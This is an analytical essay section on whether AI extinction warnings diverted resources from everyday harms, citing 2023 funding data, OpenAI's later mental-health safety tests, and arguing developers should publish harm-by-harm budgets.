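### Money and attention in 2023

Warnings about extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023, so what happened to work on everyday harms afterwards is some evidence of whether the warnings drew resources away from it. There are five kinds of indirect evidence, and most of it counts against the claim that they did.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later gives the critics more support, because three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme risks. Online, Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most AI ethics organizations stayed level or rose, though the warnings about extreme risks may have reduced interest in copyright. Well-known AI ethics researchers gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

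The most direct evidence is about funding. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose by about two thirds. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Some of these decisions may have been made before the warnings, and grants to outside groups show little about how developers divide their own testing.

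The fifth kind of evidence is a comparison with environmental policy. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by noting that climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss, since global problems need international meetings. This defense is reasonable, but the comparison could also support the critics, because climate change may well have drawn attention away from habitat loss.

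Arvind Narayanan, who has criticized published extinction probabilities, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the groups concerned with AI ethics and those concerned with extreme risks have often benefited from each other's political work, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

### When use changes the tests

Problems that appear after release can change what a developer tests beforehand. The clearest case came in October 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance, psychosis and mania to its standard tests. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the preceding update, and outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies.

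Scores from before that update suggest that it matters which harms are on the standard list. Replies met OpenAI's standard in 77% of test conversations about suicide, which was already on the list, but in only 50% of those about emotional dependence and, according to The Decoder, 27% of those about psychosis and mania. The figure for psychosis and mania was 92% after the update. The three sets of tests may not be equally difficult, so the comparison is imperfect.

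OpenAI kept using the new tests after the publicity faded, and its report on GPT-5.1 includes them along with early measurements from real traffic. OpenAI explains that the pre-release tests are closer to a worst case because they mostly use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher on tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

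OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, still includes tests on mental health and adds the first separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and its tests of dangerous abilities at the highest. In its report on GPT-5.6, the company writes that it built tests from difficult real conversations because models had come close to the top score on the older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes improvements on such requests and more consistent limits for users under 18.

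This is strong evidence against the claim that developers ignore everyday harms altogether, at least for OpenAI. But OpenAI made the change only after reports of people in crisis, when it was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenager. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they help a product gain users, affect business figures or are required by regulators. Developers are therefore more likely to test for harms that the public can trace to a product than for harms to people who never appear in a chat, such as badly paid data labelers or job applicants rejected by a hiring model.

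### The missing budgets

None of these studies contains a budget, and the few figures that developers publish are hard to compare. OpenAI has disclosed how many experts helped with its mental health work, but not how many hours they spent on it. It has reported the compute used to monitor its Astra model only as a share of the compute used for the monitored work, so outsiders cannot tell which effort is larger.

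To show whether everyday harms are neglected, developers would have to publish the staff time, money and computing they spend on each harm category, with separate figures for tests before release, monitoring and repairs. They would also need a rule for counting work that benefits several categories, such as OpenAI's methods for recognizing danger that builds up over a conversation. Government institutes and foundations would have to publish comparable figures, because a harm that one developer neglects may get plenty of effort elsewhere.

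Even with complete budgets, judging which harms are neglected would require estimates of how much harm each unit of effort averts. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot disclosed that it spends five of its ten units on bad replies to people in distress and five on biological weapons. If testing reduces harm slowly for bad replies and quickly for weapons (k = 0.1 and 1), bad replies should get 9.1 units and are badly neglected. If testing reduces harm very quickly for bad replies and slowly for weapons (k = 2 and 0.2), bad replies should get only 3.0 units, and biological weapons are neglected.
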